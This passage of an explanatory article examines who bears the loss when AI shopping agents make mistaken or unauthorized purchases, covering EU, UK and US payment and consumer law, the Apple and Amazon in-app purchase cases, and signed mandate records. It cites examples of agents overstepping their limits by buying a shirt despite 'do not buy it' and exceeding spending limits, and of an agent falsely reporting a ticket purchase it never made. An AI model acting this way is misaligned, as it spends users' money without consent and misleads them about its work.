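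A buyer who loses a dispute with the bank can pursue the company behind the assistant, but Mondaq considers the outcome of that dispute more uncertain. It depends largely on the terms of service, which the company wrote. California is examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

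### Consent in EU and UK payment law

The EU's Payment Services Directive (2015/2366) and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. For an unauthorized payment, the bank must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day. The customer can bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, in some cases involving a lost or stolen card, and all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

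This favors the buyer whose agent spent too much. Someone who signed a €120 limit didn't consent to a €140 payment, so the bank should refund it. The bank might reply that the agreed form of consent was the agent's digital signature, which was valid. That argument is weaker if the agreed form included the limit, as it does under AP2, but no court seems to have decided the question.

A buyer who approved the exact order has consented, whether or not they read it. The bank then owes nothing, and the buyer has to rely on the right of withdrawal or the shop's goodwill.

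A buyer who approved a card payment without knowing the exact amount, as with an AP2 open mandate, can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who set a €120 limit and paid €112 has no claim, but a buyer whose limit became €12,000 because a developer confused euros with cents could have a good one.

The main risk for a buyer who approved nothing is being found grossly negligent. Giving an agent a banking password might count as gross negligence, especially if the bank's terms forbid it, but using a connection that the bank offers should not. The UK Treasury consulted this year on whether agent payments require changes to the rules on consent and liability. The consultation closed on October 6, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

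A refund from the bank doesn't cancel the sale. The shop can still demand payment if the agent had legal authority to buy, which depends on national contract law.

### The duty to offer a chance to correct

Some rules depend on whether the seller gave the buyer a chance to catch a mistake before the order went through. One is section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It applies when a person makes an error while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a program that acts without human review, such as an ordinary online checkout.

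Someone who types 11 pairs of socks instead of 1 can avoid the order if the checkout gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. To do so, they must also notify the shop promptly once they learn of the error, take reasonable steps to return the socks, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms. A confirmation screen showing "11 pairs" defeats the claim, even if the buyer doesn't look at it.

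Similarly, under the EU's E-Commerce Directive (2000/31/EC), a shop must give customers an effective way to find and correct input errors before they place an order. The directive leaves most consequences of a breach to national law. In the UK, the customer can cancel the contract if the shop didn't provide this, unless a court decides otherwise.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires a shop to clearly show the main features of the product and the total price just before the customer orders. If ordering involves a button, its label must say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise the customer doesn't have to honor the contract. In a 2022 dispute over hotel rooms, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that only the words on the button count, not text elsewhere on the page.

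### What changes when the agent presses the button?

The American rule fits AI assistants badly because it covers errors that a person makes with somebody else's program. If the buyer's own assistant enters the wrong number, the person didn't make the error. If the buyer gives the assistant the wrong number, the buyer made the error with their own assistant, not with the shop's checkout. A court could stretch the wording, perhaps by treating the assistant as its provider's program. Otherwise the buyer must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is usually harder to use.

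It fits better when a company's AI takes an order. If a caller to a theater says Friday but means Saturday, a read-back lets them correct it. If the agent mishears "two" as "ten", the caller made no error, and the theater will struggle to show that anyone agreed to ten tickets. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses to make sure their agents respect customers' legal rights. According to the law firm TLT, businesses remain fully responsible for what their agents say and do, even if another company built the agents.

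An AI agent can also read a correction page accurately and still miss a mistake, because the page only helps someone who knows what the buyer meant. If the agent was mistakenly told to buy 11 pairs of socks and the page shows 11 pairs, it continues with the order.

The EU button requires the buyer to explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, and Busch considers it unresolved whether an agent can do this on the buyer's behalf. When an agent operates an ordinary website, the shop has shown the right button and may not be able to tell that no human saw it. A court would probably be reluctant to let the buyer escape the contract, much as it would if a human assistant had clicked.

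If the agent orders through a direct software connection, there may be no order button. Busch argues that some screen-based duties then become structurally impossible to meet. The buyer might be able to walk away from such a contract, which gives shops a good reason to insist on human approval.

Approval inside the assistant's app could solve this if the app shows the product and total beside a button such as "Pay €112". A button labelled "Approve" or "Looks good" would be riskier. The shop has the legal duty, but the assistant's company chooses the button's wording, so a shop could lose a sale because of another company's choice. With an open mandate, the buyer acknowledges a future payment before anyone knows the final product or price, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to show both just before the order.

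### Fifteen minutes of purchases on one password

In January 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Apple would refund at least $32.5 million for purchases children had made inside apps. When a parent typed a password to approve one purchase, Apple allowed further purchases for 15 minutes without asking again. According to the FTC, Apple didn't tell parents about this window. Individual charges ranged from 99 cents to $99.99.

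The settlement required Apple to get "express, informed consent". For a single charge, Apple had to show the purchase, the amount and the account to be billed. It could also ask for consent to future charges, but only if it explained what they covered and how to withdraw consent. The order therefore allowed both per-action consent and standing rules, but Apple couldn't present one as the other.

One commissioner, Joshua Wright, dissented, arguing that the 15-minute window saved most customers from typing their password repeatedly and that few had suffered harm. Approval requests today involve much the same trade-off, and the order sensibly kept the window and required Apple to disclose it.

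Amazon fought a similar case in court. It introduced in-app purchases in November 2011 without requiring a password, then began requiring one in March 2012 for single charges above $20. Under later versions, entering a password could allow further purchases without one for 15 minutes to an hour. In April 2016 a federal judge found Amazon liable for billing parents without their informed consent. The judge rejected the argument that refunds cured the problem, partly because customers had to spend time getting them. The court declined to grant an injunction against future violations, but Amazon set up refunds in 2017 for which more than $70 million in charges could qualify.

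In both the Apple and Amazon cases, a company had approval for one thing and used it to charge for another. An AI assistant that treats "yes, order the milk" as permission to spend for the rest of the session would invite the same complaint, and so would one that hides what a standing rule covers. The cases don't establish who pays for an AI agent's mistake, because Apple's was a settlement, Amazon's came from a single trial court, and the parents had not appointed their children to shop for them.

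Who bears the loss could matter soon. According to Chargeflow, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in the US on November 13, 2026, with a fingerprint or face scan for each payment, and plans to add spending limits and purchases that users approve in advance. At an event in September, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said this was not the time for new laws on AI agents and warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame. His remarks suggest that the FTC would apply its existing powers.

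### Losses larger than the price

Payment law deals with the charge but not with most of its consequences. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes a panel whose moderator imagined an agent that reports buying a plane ticket it never bought. The traveler finds out at the airport and has no charge to dispute. The loss is the price of a last-minute fare, or a missed wedding.

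Physical damage comes under other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and covers injury and property damage caused by defective products. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A family whose assistant turns on a heater by mistake and causes a fire could therefore have a claim under the directive, while a shopper who received the wrong shoes would not. Someone who approved unlocking a door and was then burgled would probably turn to their home insurance first.

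### Does a good record protect the user or the company?

AP2's signed mandates can show what each party saw, but not who should bear the loss. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 "but do not buy it". The agent buys one. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's company has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

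Luitel proposes that the assistant's company sign a record linking the user, the agent and the specific task, and that other companies check this record before each action. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require certain agents to keep records in real time and have a federal agency develop standards for them. It would not expressly require evidence connecting the whole purchase across companies.

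Bankers discussed the same gap in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. An enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This seems the fairest rule for the second and third cases, because only the provider can fix the software, and it can spread the cost over many customers.

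Article 26 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, would let consumers choose whether an agent has to confirm every contract, some contracts or none. If the agent's provider earns money from a proposed contract, the agent would have to disclose that and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting they had chosen. But the article leaves the validity of contracts to national law and doesn't cover financial services, so it wouldn't settle who bears the loss. Parliament and the member states had not yet taken positions in mid-November, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

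These records could turn an approval click into a way to blame the user. Yan's participants often approved overreach when asked, so a click is weak evidence that someone wanted the action. But it is strong legal evidence, and it benefits the company that designs the approval screen.

But users may be even worse off without a record. In the shirt case, the user's best evidence is the instruction "do not buy it", and a signed $120 limit is the best evidence against a $140 charge. The law also puts much of the burden of proof on banks. In the US, a bank must prove that a transfer was authorized before it can hold the customer liable. Under EU and UK rules, a record that someone used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. A detailed record can therefore defeat a bank's claim as well as support it, provided the user can get a copy without relying on the company they are in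 a dispute with.

Records probably help users in the second and third cases and hurt them in the first. The bigger problem is that if approval moves the loss to the user, companies gain by asking about everything, even when nobody is really checking. Suppose the assistant's company pays only for mistakes that nobody approved. If the $60 grocery order has a 2% chance of being a mistake, the company's expected cost is $1.20 per order without approval. If it asks for approval and the user catches 60% of mistakes, the request prevents 72 cents of that loss and moves the other 48 cents to the user. If a tired user catches only 5%, the request prevents 6 cents and moves $1.14. The company saves the full $1.20 either way.

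Courts or regulators could weaken that incentive by giving an approval less weight when the company can't show that its approval requests help customers catch mistakes. A payment company could test its requests with harmless fake orders, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If customers approved most of the fake orders, the company would have a weak case for making them pay for real mistakes.
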